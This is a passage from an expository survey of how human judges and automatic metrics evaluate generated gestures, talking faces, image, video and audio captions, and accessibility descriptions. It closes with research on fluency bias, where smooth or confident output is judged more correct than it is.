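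The systems ranked quite differently on human-likeness than on the other two tests. Kucherenko and colleagues take this as a sign that they had separated the judgments. That is plausible, although the matching scores were so close together that chance alone would have changed some of the ranking.

Researchers rarely have human judges compare gesture-generation systems directly with each other. Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard*, reviewed 24 papers on three-dimensional gesture generation published since 2022. The 24 systems form 276 pairs. Human judges had compared the two systems directly in only 19 pairs, and in another 55 they had compared both with the same third system. The remaining 202 pairs, or 73%, had neither kind of comparison.

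Indirect comparisons were rarely usable either, because the studies differed in their methods. Some researchers asked "Which motion is most believable?" and others "Does the motion resemble a real human?" Some made judges pick a winner, others allowed ties, and others used five-point ratings. The motion was shown on anything from a stick-like skeleton to a detailed body. Researchers rarely described their judges, and none released the videos the judges watched. Nagy and colleagues also point out that most papers still test how well motion matches speech by changing only the question, the method that failed in 2020. They conclude that nobody can say which gesture system is currently the best.

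The three challenges had 250, 822 and 1,223 participants by their count, roughly ten times the usual number in the field. (The larger totals add up several tests, and one person could take more than one.)

### Separating the lips from the rest of the face

Researchers who test talking faces can't always turn the sound off, because lip-sync is the main thing they want to measure, but they can remove other distractions. Chu, Goswami and colleagues (2025) argue in *ARTalk*, a paper on animating a three-dimensional head from speech, that head movement strongly influences how people judge lip-sync. They therefore showed one set of videos with every head held still, and asked judges which of two animations had the better lip-sync and which had the more natural expression. Judges rated head movement in a second set, where the heads moved.

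Lips are easier to judge when the head is still, but users will watch heads that move. A system that wins on still heads could lose its advantage when a nod falls on the wrong word, so the second set of videos is necessary.

Chu and colleagues also played the real recording beside each pair as a reference. A reference is a fairer standard for lip movements than for a voice, because speakers have to close their lips for "p", "b" and "m" whatever their mood. It is less fair for eyebrow and head movements, which are only loosely related to the words.

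In *Beyond Lip Sync*, a paper on re-animating a speaker's mouth to fit new audio, Tang (2026) used a different layout, with the real recording at the top of the screen as a reference and eight anonymous videos below it. All of them ran silently until the judge selected one, and the sound then moved to that video. Judges picked the best video separately on four criteria: how much the mouth looked like the same person's, how untouched the face looked outside the mouth, how realistic the video was, and how well the mouth matched the timing of the speech.

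The answers to the four questions were not independent. The eight systems ranked in exactly the same order on realism and on the face outside the mouth. Their lip-sync ranking also had a rank correlation of 0.83 with a measure of fine detail inside the mouth, such as the gaps between teeth, which has nothing to do with timing. The better systems may be better at everything, or judges may have favoured sharper teeth when asked about lip-sync. Eight systems are too few to tell which.

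Tang discarded three of the 22 judges. Two had answered faster than anyone could watch the videos, and one had picked the same video on all four questions on almost every screen. That judge may have been careless, but an honest judge whose overall impression influenced every answer would have done the same. Removing such judges makes the answers to the four questions look less related than they are.

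A version of the GENEA matching test could help to isolate the timing of lip movements. Researchers could pair each video with a copy whose sound is a fraction of a second late, since judges would too easily spot lips that belong to a different sentence. If judges couldn't tell the two versions apart, the system's lip movements would be too vague to show the delay.

### What 20 or 30 judges can separate

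Most studies of talking faces use far smaller panels than the GENEA challenges. In *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 methods and real recordings by asking raters which of two videos looked more realistic. In *No Distillation Needed*, Han, Markovic and colleagues (October 2026) compared FaceGAN, their system for animating a face in real time, with four rival systems. The table sets these two studies beside those of Chu and Tang. Its margins of error assume a result near 50% and independent answers.

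| Study | Judges | Task | Answers behind each result | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 28 | Choose between two animations, with a real recording as reference | Probably 84 per rival | ±11 |
| Quignon and colleagues | 23 | Choose the more realistic of two videos | 23 per pair of methods; 391 per method | ±20; ±5 |
| Tang | 19 | Pick the best of eight videos, with a real recording as reference | 380 per question | ±5 |
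| Han and colleagues | 19 | Choose between two videos | 76 to 190 per rival | ±7 to ±11 |

Two of these figures are inferred. Quignon and colleagues collected 3,519 answers and each judge saw all 153 pairs, which implies 23 judges. Chu and colleagues report 2,352 comparisons, but their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of votes out of 84, which suggests that each percentage is based on 84 votes. If so, the 63% preference on lip-sync for their system over its closest rival, DiffPoseTalk, is probably real, but the 60% preference on expression could be chance.

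The totals can look more precise than they are. Han and colleagues report 684 comparisons, but the margins in their results are consistent with about 570, divided among the four competing methods. The next table shows how often judges preferred FaceGAN, with the second column calculated from the margins.

| Rival | Comparisons | Lip-sync | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallingwater | 190 | 45.3% ± 7.1 | 55.3% ± 7.1 |
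| DiffPoseTalk | 190 | 52.1% ± 7.1 | 52.1% ± 7.1 |
| ARTalk | 114 | 45.6% ± 9.1 | 61.1% ± 9.0 |
| MemoryTalker | 76 | 67.1% ± 10.6 | 68.4% ± 10.5 |
| All four | 570 | 50.5% ± 4.1 | 57.1% ± 4.1 |

A system has to win about 57% of 190 comparisons, or about 61% of 76, for the result to differ reliably from an even split. Only three of the eight results against single rivals meet that threshold, namely naturalness against ARTalk and both questions against MemoryTalker. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the single-rival comparisons can detect only differences of roughly ten points or more.

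The conclusion that FaceGAN is level with its rivals on lip-sync rests on a pooled figure that depends heavily on MemoryTalker, the weakest of the four. Without MemoryTalker, FaceGAN won about 48% of the remaining 494 comparisons, with a margin of error of 4.4 points, so it could be level with the other three or lose to them as often as 56% of the time. The true margins of error are probably wider, because only 19 people gave all the answers. In the 2022 GENEA rating tests, every comparison between two systems used at least 600 pairs of ratings.

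Tang's design has a different weakness. Judges pick only the best of eight videos, so a system that comes second on every screen gets no votes, the same as one that always comes last. The votes are therefore good evidence of which system is best but poor evidence of how the others rank.

### When a program scores the lips

Small panels are one reason researchers also report automatic scores. The usual ones for lip-sync come from SyncNet, a neural network that converts short stretches of sound and of mouth movement into lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. It repeats this with the sound shifted by up to ten frames in each direction. LSE-D is the smallest distance across these shifts, and lower is better. LSE-C is the median distance minus the smallest, and higher is better.

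Quignon and colleagues compared these scores with their judges' choices. Wav2Lip, a 2020 method trained with SyncNet, had the best SyncNet scores but was among the methods the judges chose least. Across all 17 methods, the rank correlations between the two scores and the judges' choices were −0.16 and −0.27, neither reliably different from zero.

This doesn't prove that SyncNet measures synchronisation badly, because the judges had answered a question about realism. Wav2Lip generates only the mouth and pastes it into an existing video, and Tang describes its mouths as blurred. People could have rejected a blurred mouth even if its timing was perfect.

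Two other findings do count against the scores. Quignon and colleagues changed only the audio format of a set of videos, a change people would not notice, and the scores moved by 0.4 on average and by as much as 1.2. In Tang's comparison, four of the eight systems scored better than the real recordings on both LSE-C and LSE-D, though a generated mouth can hardly be better synchronised than the speaker's own. Tang's system beat the real recordings by 0.22 on LSE-C, which is less than the average change from switching the audio format.

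As a replacement, Quignon and colleagues propose an average of eight measures, including the sharpness of the mouth, the movement of the head and eyebrows, and how still the lips stay during silence. Each measure scores how close a generated video comes to real ones. The average had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the judges' choices (95% interval 0.65 to 0.97), while its lip-sync measure alone reached only 0.40. The average therefore predicts which face people find realistic much better than it predicts whether the lips are in sync. Developers who trained a system to score well on it could also make it unreliable, as they did with the SyncNet scores.

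Han and colleagues' results allow a more direct check because their judges answered a question about lip-sync. On that paper's automatic lip-sync score, FaceGAN reached 0.88, MemoryTalker 0.53 and ARTalk 0.23. Judges preferred FaceGAN's lip-sync to MemoryTalker's 67% of the time, but to ARTalk's only 46% of the time. If the score matched what people see, FaceGAN should have won more often against ARTalk than against MemoryTalker.

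## Judging descriptions of images, video and sound

Judges can check a description against its source. If a photograph shows two dogs, they can see that a caption about three dogs is wrong. They can also check generated speech against its script to catch misread words, but they can't use the script to determine whether the voice sounds natural.

Researchers can ask about correctness and relevance separately from grammar. For example, "Cat sit on keyboard" is ungrammatical, but it may be true and cover everything important.

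Some early scales mixed correctness with relevance. The thesis *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) describes one with four options: no errors, minor errors, somewhat related to the image, and unrelated to it. The first two options concern correctness and the last two relevance, so an error-free caption about an unimportant detail fits both "no errors" and "somewhat related to the image".

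### The 2015 COCO captioning challenge

COCO is a collection of everyday photographs with captions by crowd workers, about ten words each. In 2015, teams competed to caption new photographs automatically. Judges assessed the 15 most promising entries and a set of human captions on five measures:

1. the share of captions that were as good as or better than a human caption
2. the share that passed a Turing test, meaning that judges took them for a person's work
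3. average correctness, from 1 to 5
4. average amount of detail, from 1 to 5
5. the share that resembled a human description

Only the first two decided the winner. The table gives results from *Show and Tell* (2016), the Google team's paper, for human captions and four leading entries.

| Measure | Human captions | Google | MSR (Microsoft) | MSR Captivator | Montreal/Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
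| As good as a human caption or better | 63.8% | 27.3% | 26.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Passed the Turing test | 67.5% | 31.7% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 27.2% |
| Correctness | 4.84 | 4.11 | 4.14 | 4.15 | 3.93 |
| Detail | 3.43 | 2.74 | 2.66 | 2.57 | 2.83 |
| Similar to a human description | 35.2% | 23.3% | 23.4% | 23.3% | 19.7% |
| Final place | – | 1st (tie) | 1st (tie) | 3rd (tie) | 3rd (tie) |

Human captions failed the Turing test a third of the time, and 36% of them were judged worse than another person's caption, so the realistic ceiling is well below 100%, as it is with gestures. Of the two entries that tied for third, MSR Captivator was the most correct of the four and gave the least detail, while Montreal/Toronto gave the most detail and made the most errors. The two measures that decided the ranking did not show this difference, which a developer would want to know.

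Automatic metrics reversed the result. CIDEr scores a caption by how closely its wording matches captions that several people wrote for the same picture. The best entry scored 0.943 and the human captions 0.854, which put the human captions eighth. On BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, the best entry scored 0.309 and the human captions 0.217.

Stock phrases probably explain part of this. Google's system at first repeated captions from its training data 80% of the time, and an adjustment cut this to 60%. Common phrases often match what several people wrote, while a person who describes an unusual detail uses words that nobody else chose. *Show and Tell* reports that systems with better automatic scores were still generally better, so the metrics were more useful for comparing programs with each other than with people.

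### Film clips and the blind viewer

The Large Scale Movie Description Challenge, also held in 2015, used clips from films. Its human reference sentences came from film scripts and from audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. *Movie Description* (2016) explains how crowd workers judged 1,200 clips. For each clip they ranked five sentences, one from each of four systems plus the reference, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They did this four times, for:

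- grammar, meaning how fluent and readable the sentence was, whatever its content
- correctness, meaning how well the content matched the clip, even if it was incomplete
- relevance, meaning whether it covered the more important events and objects
- usefulness to a blind person who wants to follow the film

The table shows average ranks, so lower is better.

| Source | Grammar | Correctness | Relevance | Usefulness | Words per sentence |
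|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3.13 | 1.88 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 8.7 |
| Frame-Video-Concept Fusion | 2.70 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 5.2 |
| Temporal Attention | 2.71 | 3.14 | 3.31 | 3.36 | 3.6 |
| Visual-Labels | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.26 | 7.5 |
| S2VT | 3.09 | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.42 | 8.8 |

The human sentences led by a wide margin on everything except grammar, where they came fourth. The two systems with the best grammar also wrote the shortest sentences, and a sentence as simple as "Someone looks at someone" leaves little room for a grammatical mistake. Temporal Attention produced only 133 different sentences for the whole test set, compared with more than 9,300 in the human references.

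Frame-Video-Concept Fusion won the contest because it led the other systems on grammar, correctness and relevance. Visual-Labels came first on usefulness, but its lead over Frame-Video-Concept Fusion was 0.03 of a rank, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest, perhaps rightly, that judges answering this question forgave errors more readily and paid more attention to how informative a sentence was. Ranks, like preference tests, can't show whether any of the four systems was good enough to help a blind viewer.

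The organisers recruited ordinary crowd workers, who watched the clips and had to guess what blind people need. The researchers also replaced the characters' names with "Someone", so the test couldn't measure whether a system identified the characters correctly. Professional describers have since found that identifying characters is one of the main weaknesses of AI film description.

### Precision, recall and penalties

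Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, wanted scores that readers could take apart. Their protocol, THumB, measures correctness as precision and coverage of the important content as recall. It works as follows:

1. An annotator sees a photograph and five captions in shuffled order, four from systems and one from a person.
2. The annotator scores each caption's precision from 1 to 5.
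3. The annotator mentally corrects any errors already counted, then scores recall from 1 to 5. This stops one mistake from costing points twice.
4. The total is the average of the two scores minus penalties for poor wording. A slip that a grammar checker could fix costs 0.1, and a broken or ambiguous sentence costs 0.5 or more. Needless repetition costs 0.5, as does a comment on somebody's looks, and seriously offensive wording costs 2.
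5. A second annotator checks the scores and changes them where necessary.

One photograph shows an otter with two frisbees. A system that described a dog with one frisbee got 3 for precision. To score recall, the annotators treated the dog as an otter and the one frisbee as two, and gave the caption 4. Another system described a small animal with three frisbees. It got 4 for precision, since an otter is a small animal, but 3 for recall, because "small animal" is vague. Both captions average 3.5, but the first system needs better animal recognition and the second needs more specific captions.

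Kasai and colleagues scored captions for 500 COCO photographs. The table lists their results alongside CIDEr scores, scaled so that the 2015 scores would be 94.3 and 85.4.

| Source | Precision | Recall | Average fluency penalty | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
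| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

Human captions had the highest precision and recall. They again did worst on wording, though the penalty was tiny. Their CIDEr score was level with the weakest system's, and they ranked 250th on the public COCO leaderboard, which used CIDEr.

A picture of a burst fire hydrant shows how this happens. A system's caption said that a red hydrant was spraying water on a street, and it earned 5 for precision, 3 for recall and a CIDEr score of 205. A person's caption, which also mentioned that the hydrant was broken and that the spray had made a rainbow, earned 5 for both precision and recall but a CIDEr score of only 121.

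The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 for precision and 0.82 for recall (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the second annotator started from the first one's scores, and it is easier to leave a score alone than to change it. Independent judges would probably agree less, especially if they hadn't written the rules together, as these four researchers had. The captions were also short, and the systems are now several generations old.

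### Contests between long captions

Current systems write captions a paragraph long instead of ten words. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) first had judges rate these longer captions from 1 to 5. Nearly all the captions covered the main content of the picture, so the judges struggled to grade them and agreed poorly. The researchers switched to a preference test that allowed ties, using captions from 14 systems and from human writers, and turned the choices into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model.

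The judges, graduate students in language processing, gave 6,522 answers between October 2024 and February 2025. An answer took 142 seconds on average, for a total of about 257 hours. Their instructions were to penalize captions severely for mentioning objects that weren't in the picture and not to reward length for its own sake. They could also imagine describing the picture to a visually impaired person, or read the caption first and ask themselves what picture it brought to mind.

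GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, matched or beat the human writers, whose captions sometimes missed details. Most open models did much worse. The systems made mistakes that few people would make. One described a row of tomato slices as painted shields, and another read a clock showing about 1:07 as 1:53.

Judges agree much less often when the captions are close in quality. In *CapArena*, agreement was 78% on 400 pairs. In a breakdown that counts ties, it fell from 81% for captions from systems far apart in the ranking to 62% for systems close together. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differing views about which parts of a picture matter. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight judges agreed 95% of the time, but many of their pairs set a very good caption against a very bad one. Clear criteria may also help. In *Devils in Question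 Relay* (2026), people comparing captions of mixed-up sound and video had reference texts for both the right content and the content to leave out, and they agreed 93% of the time on sound and 90% on video.

Always picking the longer caption would have matched the *CapArena* judges 58.5% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. The votes don't show whether the longer captions were better or length swayed the judges despite the instructions.

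Later comparisons have also favoured machine-written captions. In *RubiCap* (2026), expert annotators compared captions of the same photographs from five sources, including expert writers. They chose captions from RubiCap-7B, a small model, in 70% of the comparisons that included them, and preferred them to the expert writers' captions. The human captions gave more accurate counts of objects, but often left out labels and names that were hard to transcribe. In *MONET* (2026), a study with 5,000 images, longer captions from two AI models beat the images' original captions, although raters were warned that long captions can contain invented details.

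Whether a model beats "human captions" depends on which people wrote them and how much they had to write. A caption's style can also reveal its source even when the source is hidden. The *RubiCap* annotators noticed that the human writers used capital letters inconsistently and that one model filled its captions with headings and bullet points, so they could probably guess some of the sources.

Some successors to *CapArena* no longer use human judges. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026), an AI model picks the winning captions. The researchers also measure how well a text-only model answers questions about images from the captions alone, which comes closer to testing whether a caption is useful.

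### Checking one claim at a time

Judges can also check each claim in a caption. "A man in a red hat is walking two dogs" contains at least five: there is a man, he is wearing a hat, it is red, he is walking dogs, and there are two of them. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses this formula:

precision = supported claims / (supported claims + unsupported claims)

Counting the claims in a description keeps padding from being mistaken for information. Claims that nobody can verify, such as "the mood is peaceful", don't count. In one paper, one model's captions were seven times as long as another's but contained only 1.35 times as many claims (18 against 13.3).

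How uncertain claims are scored can change the result a great deal. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), volunteers checked 111 claims from one set of captions against the images and answered "yes" for 78.4%, "uncertain" for 19.8% and "no" for none. Precision is 100% under the formula above, but about 80% if uncertain claims count as failures.

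The size of the unit being judged also affects the score. A caption with four sentences, 20 claims and one wrong colour is 75% correct by sentence and 95% correct by claim. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) has annotators label whole sentences as correct or incorrect, and 97% of the labels were right in a recheck of 539 sentences. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has annotators highlight only the few characters that would need to change.

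A caption with a single safe claim would score well on precision alone, so researchers also need to count omissions. In *VCap* (2026), five systems captioned the same 500 images. An AI model compared each caption with the other four and listed missing facts and claims that conflicted with the image. An automatic filter removed obvious mistakes from the list, and people then confirmed or rejected the remaining items.

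| System | Average words | Errors listed | Errors confirmed | Omissions listed | Omissions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCap | 1,511 | 993 | 494 | 7,563 | 4,137 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 497 | 1,429 | 442 | 7,318 | 4,289 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 446 | 1,459 | 576 | 11,906 | 6,964 |
| GPT-5.4 | 372 | 1,851 | 996 | 13,257 | 7,997 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 351 | 1,367 | 593 | 15,684 | 9,749 |

Human checkers confirmed only 44% of the listed errors and 59% of the listed omissions. Without this check, the ranking would have changed, because Seed 2.0 Pro had more listed errors than VCap but fewer confirmed ones.

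The omission counts favour long captions. VCap's captions were compared with texts of 350 to 500 words, while every other system's captions were also compared with VCap's 1,511 words and all the facts in them. A fact that all five systems missed is not counted as an omission. The count also does not penalise length, although 1,511 words take about ten minutes to read aloud, and few blind people would want that for one photograph.

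### Captions for sound

Judges of audio captions usually listen to a clip and choose between two captions. In *SonicCaps* (2026), listeners preferred the new machine-written captions to human-written ones from an older dataset, AudioCaps. Agreement can be modest, with a kappa between 0.41 and 0.45 in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), perhaps because different sources, such as rain on a roof and bacon frying in a pan, can sound alike.

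Listeners can also rate correctness and completeness separately. In *The Internet Archive Music Dataset* (2026), volunteers rated correctness by whether a caption contained anything the music didn't support, and completeness by whether it left out anything relevant. The researchers defined relevant information as genre, mood and instruments, so a caption that ignored the lyrics could still get full marks. This definition makes the ratings more consistent, but it means the researchers, not the listeners, decided what matters.

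One listener's impression is weak evidence for judging a description of how somebody speaks. In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), 13 listeners therefore each judged the same 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority choice as the answer. They excluded two other listeners who had failed quality checks.

### Blind and sighted judges

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues asked 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people to rate the same 68 descriptions, each within a Wikipedia article. Both groups rated overall quality, how easily they could imagine the image, whether the details were relevant, whether any were irrelevant, and how well the image fitted the article. Sighted people answered before seeing the image and, except for the question about imagining it,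 again afterwards.

Blind and sighted readers' ratings correlated on all five questions, so a sighted panel gives some guidance about what blind readers want. But only blind readers tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings. Sighted people usually write the descriptions, often under guidelines that recommend keeping them short, so a sighted panel could approve descriptions that are too short for blind readers. However, each description had only four ratings from blind readers, and the study can't show at what length a description becomes too long.

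A description's relevance to the article predicted blind readers' overall ratings about as strongly as how easily they could imagine the picture did. Kreiss and colleagues use the example of a park photograph showing a gazebo and a sculpture. A careful description of the gazebo suits an article about gazebos but is little use in one about sculpture. Judges who see only the picture and the description can't detect this mismatch.

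Other differences between blind and sighted raters can be mistaken for effects of sight. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), 30 blind and 90 sighted readers ranked kinds of chart description by usefulness. The highest qualification was a bachelor's degree for 60% of the blind readers and 40% of the sighted ones, so education might explain some differences in their rankings. *ContextRef* (2023) avoids this problem by having the same people rate a description before and after seeing the image. But sighted people who can't see the image are still not experienced users of descriptions. The *ContextRef* raters could also see their first answers when they gave their second, which may have discouraged them from changing their ratings.

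Blind people are the best judges of whether a description helps them, but many can't check whether it is true. In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind or low-vision people rated AI descriptions of videos higher than existing ones written by human novices on four 10-point scales, including accuracy. Six of the raters were completely blind and the rest had very limited sight, so their accuracy ratings mostly show how believable the descriptions were.

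The result was closer when AI descriptions were compared with professional ones. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), blind and low-vision participants chose professional audio description over AI description 53.6% of the time, which corresponds to 15 of 28 judgments. With so few judgments, the true figure could be from about a third to almost three quarters. Some participants preferred the AI's denser detail for action and travel clips, and the professionals' shorter text for videos with a lot of talking.

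Professional describers, who can see the film and know the craft, judged AI descriptions more harshly. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had professionals rate descriptions of films in Italian and German and mark each error by type. The two AI systems made substantially more errors and received lower ratings than human describers. Their worst errors were confusing the characters and misrepresenting or inventing events, which blind viewers can't easily notice. One system used GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model, so the gap may be smaller now.

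Accuracy doesn't guarantee a good description. Consultants in *ADx3* (2026) often found AI descriptions accurate but complained that they included unnecessary detail and repeated what viewers could infer from the dialogue. Sighted checkers who compare claims with the picture would miss these problems, so raters' comments are especially useful. In *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026), AI raters came nearly as close to the experts' ratings as human raters did, but people's comments better explained what needed fixing in a particular scene.

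### One scene, two captions

Suppose a photograph shows a man asleep on a park bench with a newspaper over his face. A dog is chewing his shoe, and nobody else is in sight. Two invented captions describe it:

- Caption A: "A weary man naps on a park bench beneath a newspaper, his loyal dog at his side, while children play nearby."
- Caption B: "Man asleep on park bench. Newspaper on face. Dog chew his shoe."

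Five judges answer one question, "Is this a good caption?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Two notice that there are no children and give caption A a 3, and the others give it a 5, averaging 4.2. Caption B gets 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, averaging 3.4, mostly because of its English. The table shows possible scores from careful judges who rate the two captions on separate criteria.

| Score | Caption A | Caption B |
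|---|---|---|
| Single overall rating | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Correctness | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage of what matters | 3 | 5 |
| Wording | 5 | 2 |
| THumB total, with a 0.3 penalty for B's wording | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Average with wording worth half | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Caption A loses points for the invented children and for leaving out the shoe, the most interesting thing in the picture. Caption B scores far higher under THumB, which treats clumsy wording as a small fault. If wording is worth half the score, caption A wins again. Separate criteria therefore don't settle which caption is better, but they show that the answer depends on how much wording should count. Judges who give a single overall rating each make that decision privately.

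In a claim check, all five of caption B's claims are true: the man is asleep, he is on a park bench, the newspaper is on his face, there is a dog, and it is chewing his shoe. Caption A has four true claims and one false one, a precision of 80%. If "weary" and "loyal" count as failures because they can't be confirmed from the picture, caption A's precision drops to four out of seven, or 57%.

A blind reader would have no reason to doubt the invented children, since parks often have them. When a caption is meant for blind readers, sighted judges should therefore check its claims first. Blind readers can then rate how useful each caption is and, once they know about both the invented children and the missing shoe, say which matters more to them.

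## Why fluent output is judged more correct than it is

Fluency bias is the tendency to judge smooth, confident output as more correct or relevant than it is. In the park example, the polished caption beat the clumsy one on a single overall rating, although it described children who weren't there. The bias should matter most when judges can't easily check the output, because they have little to go on except how it looks or sounds.

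### What is easy to take in feels true

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether it affects belief. They showed 229 students 32 statements about cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the easier statements true more often than chance, and the harder ones true about as often as chance.

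People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read, even if the ease comes only from the colour of the letters. The usual explanation is that familiar facts are easy to read, so a statement that is easy to read for another reason also feels familiar. Relying on familiarity is usually a reasonable shortcut, because people hear a true statement more often than any one false version of it. A review by Schwarz and colleagues (2020) covers similar effects of ease on judgments of popularity, trust, risk and beauty.

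The colour effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, and it has not replicated well. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online experiments modelled on a later colour study from 2008. People read high-contrast statements faster but didn't believe them more. When the researchers combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

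The evidence that repetition makes statements seem true is stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People believed repeated statements more than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), after a correction for small studies that report large effects. A judge who reads five systems' captions for one recording may see the same mistake in three of them, and the repetition may make it seem correct.

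Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it may also increase belief by strengthening the links between related ideas in memory. The well-established effect of repetition on belief therefore doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. Changing only the colour of the text isolates it better, but the results are weak and inconsistent.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how a text's tone affects which errors judges notice. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, told them to sound authoritative and persuasive, or gave no direction on tone. Crowd workers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked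 a subset themselves.

| Tone of the answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd judges | According to the researchers | Crowd figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowd judges reported fewer errors as the answers became more assertive, but the researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers. The researchers' percentages are consistent with only 48 to 59 answers for each tone, so the rise in their error rate from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. Still, their figures give no sign that confident answers were more accurate.

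The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap. Four judges marked each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counted as half an error. If each judge independently noticed an error 40% of the time, this rule would record 35% of the errors. If each noticed it 20% of the time, it would record only 10%, so halving the judges' detection rate would cut the recorded errors by more than two thirds.

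Simple wording did not have the same effect as confidence. Judges marked errors in 5.1% of the answers written in short, simple words and in 4.4% of those written in long, technical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If ease of reading made answers seem correct, judges should have trusted the simple ones more. Confidence may raise trust for another reason, perhaps because people who sound sure often know their subject.

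Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested answers with planted errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited the answers where it hadn't followed instructions. One version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A crowd panel of 377 people compared the versions in pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives some of the Elo scores, which started at 1,000 for every version.

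| Version of the answer | Crowd panel | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

In the crowd panel's ratings, major factual errors lowered an answer's Elo score by 66 points, grammatical mistakes by 76 and halving the length by 121. A correct answer should therefore beat a seriously wrong one of the same length only 59% of the time. In the experts' ratings, major errors lowered the score by 270 points, so the correct answer should win 83% of the time. Wu and Aji conclude that judges prefer factual errors to brevity or bad grammar, but this describes the crowd much better than the experts. The expert scores are rough, since each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

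Some of the crowd's tolerance was probably due to inattention. They could answer after 20 seconds, but reading two 100-word answers takes most of a minute. Inattention doesn't explain everything, though, because the same judges consistently penalised short answers, which are easier to spot than errors.

The answers in both studies came from 2023 models, and current models rarely recommend Floga. If all the systems in a test write equally well, fluency can't give one an advantage over another, but judges may still miss errors in all of them and give them scores that are too close together.

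Judges who can see the picture can check a description against it. In the 2015 film contest, judges ranked the human sentences first for correctness despite their weak grammar. Blind viewers are at greater risk of mistaking a fluent description for a correct one, because they often have only the wording to go on.

### Poor sound and foreign accents

Sound quality can affect how people judge what a speaker says. Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), played people the same conference talks and radio interviews with good or poor audio. In the first experiment, according to USC Today, 97 people watched clips of two or three minutes from a physics talk and an engineering talk, one with good sound and the other with poor sound, and rated them from 1 to 5. Poor sound lowered the ratings of the research and the researcher. Schwarz told Scientific American that listeners found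 the same scientist less qualified and less convincing, and thought the research less important.

A later experiment supports this. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the psychologist Brian Scholl and two members of his lab recorded people in situations such as a job interview or an insurance claim, then made tinny copies. They played the recordings to hundreds of people, who judged the speakers less favourably when the sound was poor. Each person heard only one recording, so the lower ratings didn't come from hearing a good clip before a bad one.

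Poor sound may also hide some of the words, and a listener who misses half an argument has good reason to find it unconvincing. An experiment can therefore show a bias only if the words stay intelligible. The same applies when listeners rate whether a synthetic voice's reply was helpful, because a low score for a muffled voice could mean that they distrusted it or that they didn't catch the answer.

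Evidence about accents is more mixed. Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010), in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, played 45 trivia statements to 28 native speakers of American English, who marked each one on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The listeners had first recorded some statements themselves, so they knew that the speakers were only reading the experimenter's text. Statements averaged 7.59 centimetres in a native accent, 6.95 in a mild foreign accent and 6.84 in a heavy one, so both foreign accents scored lower than the native accent by about a twentieth of the line.

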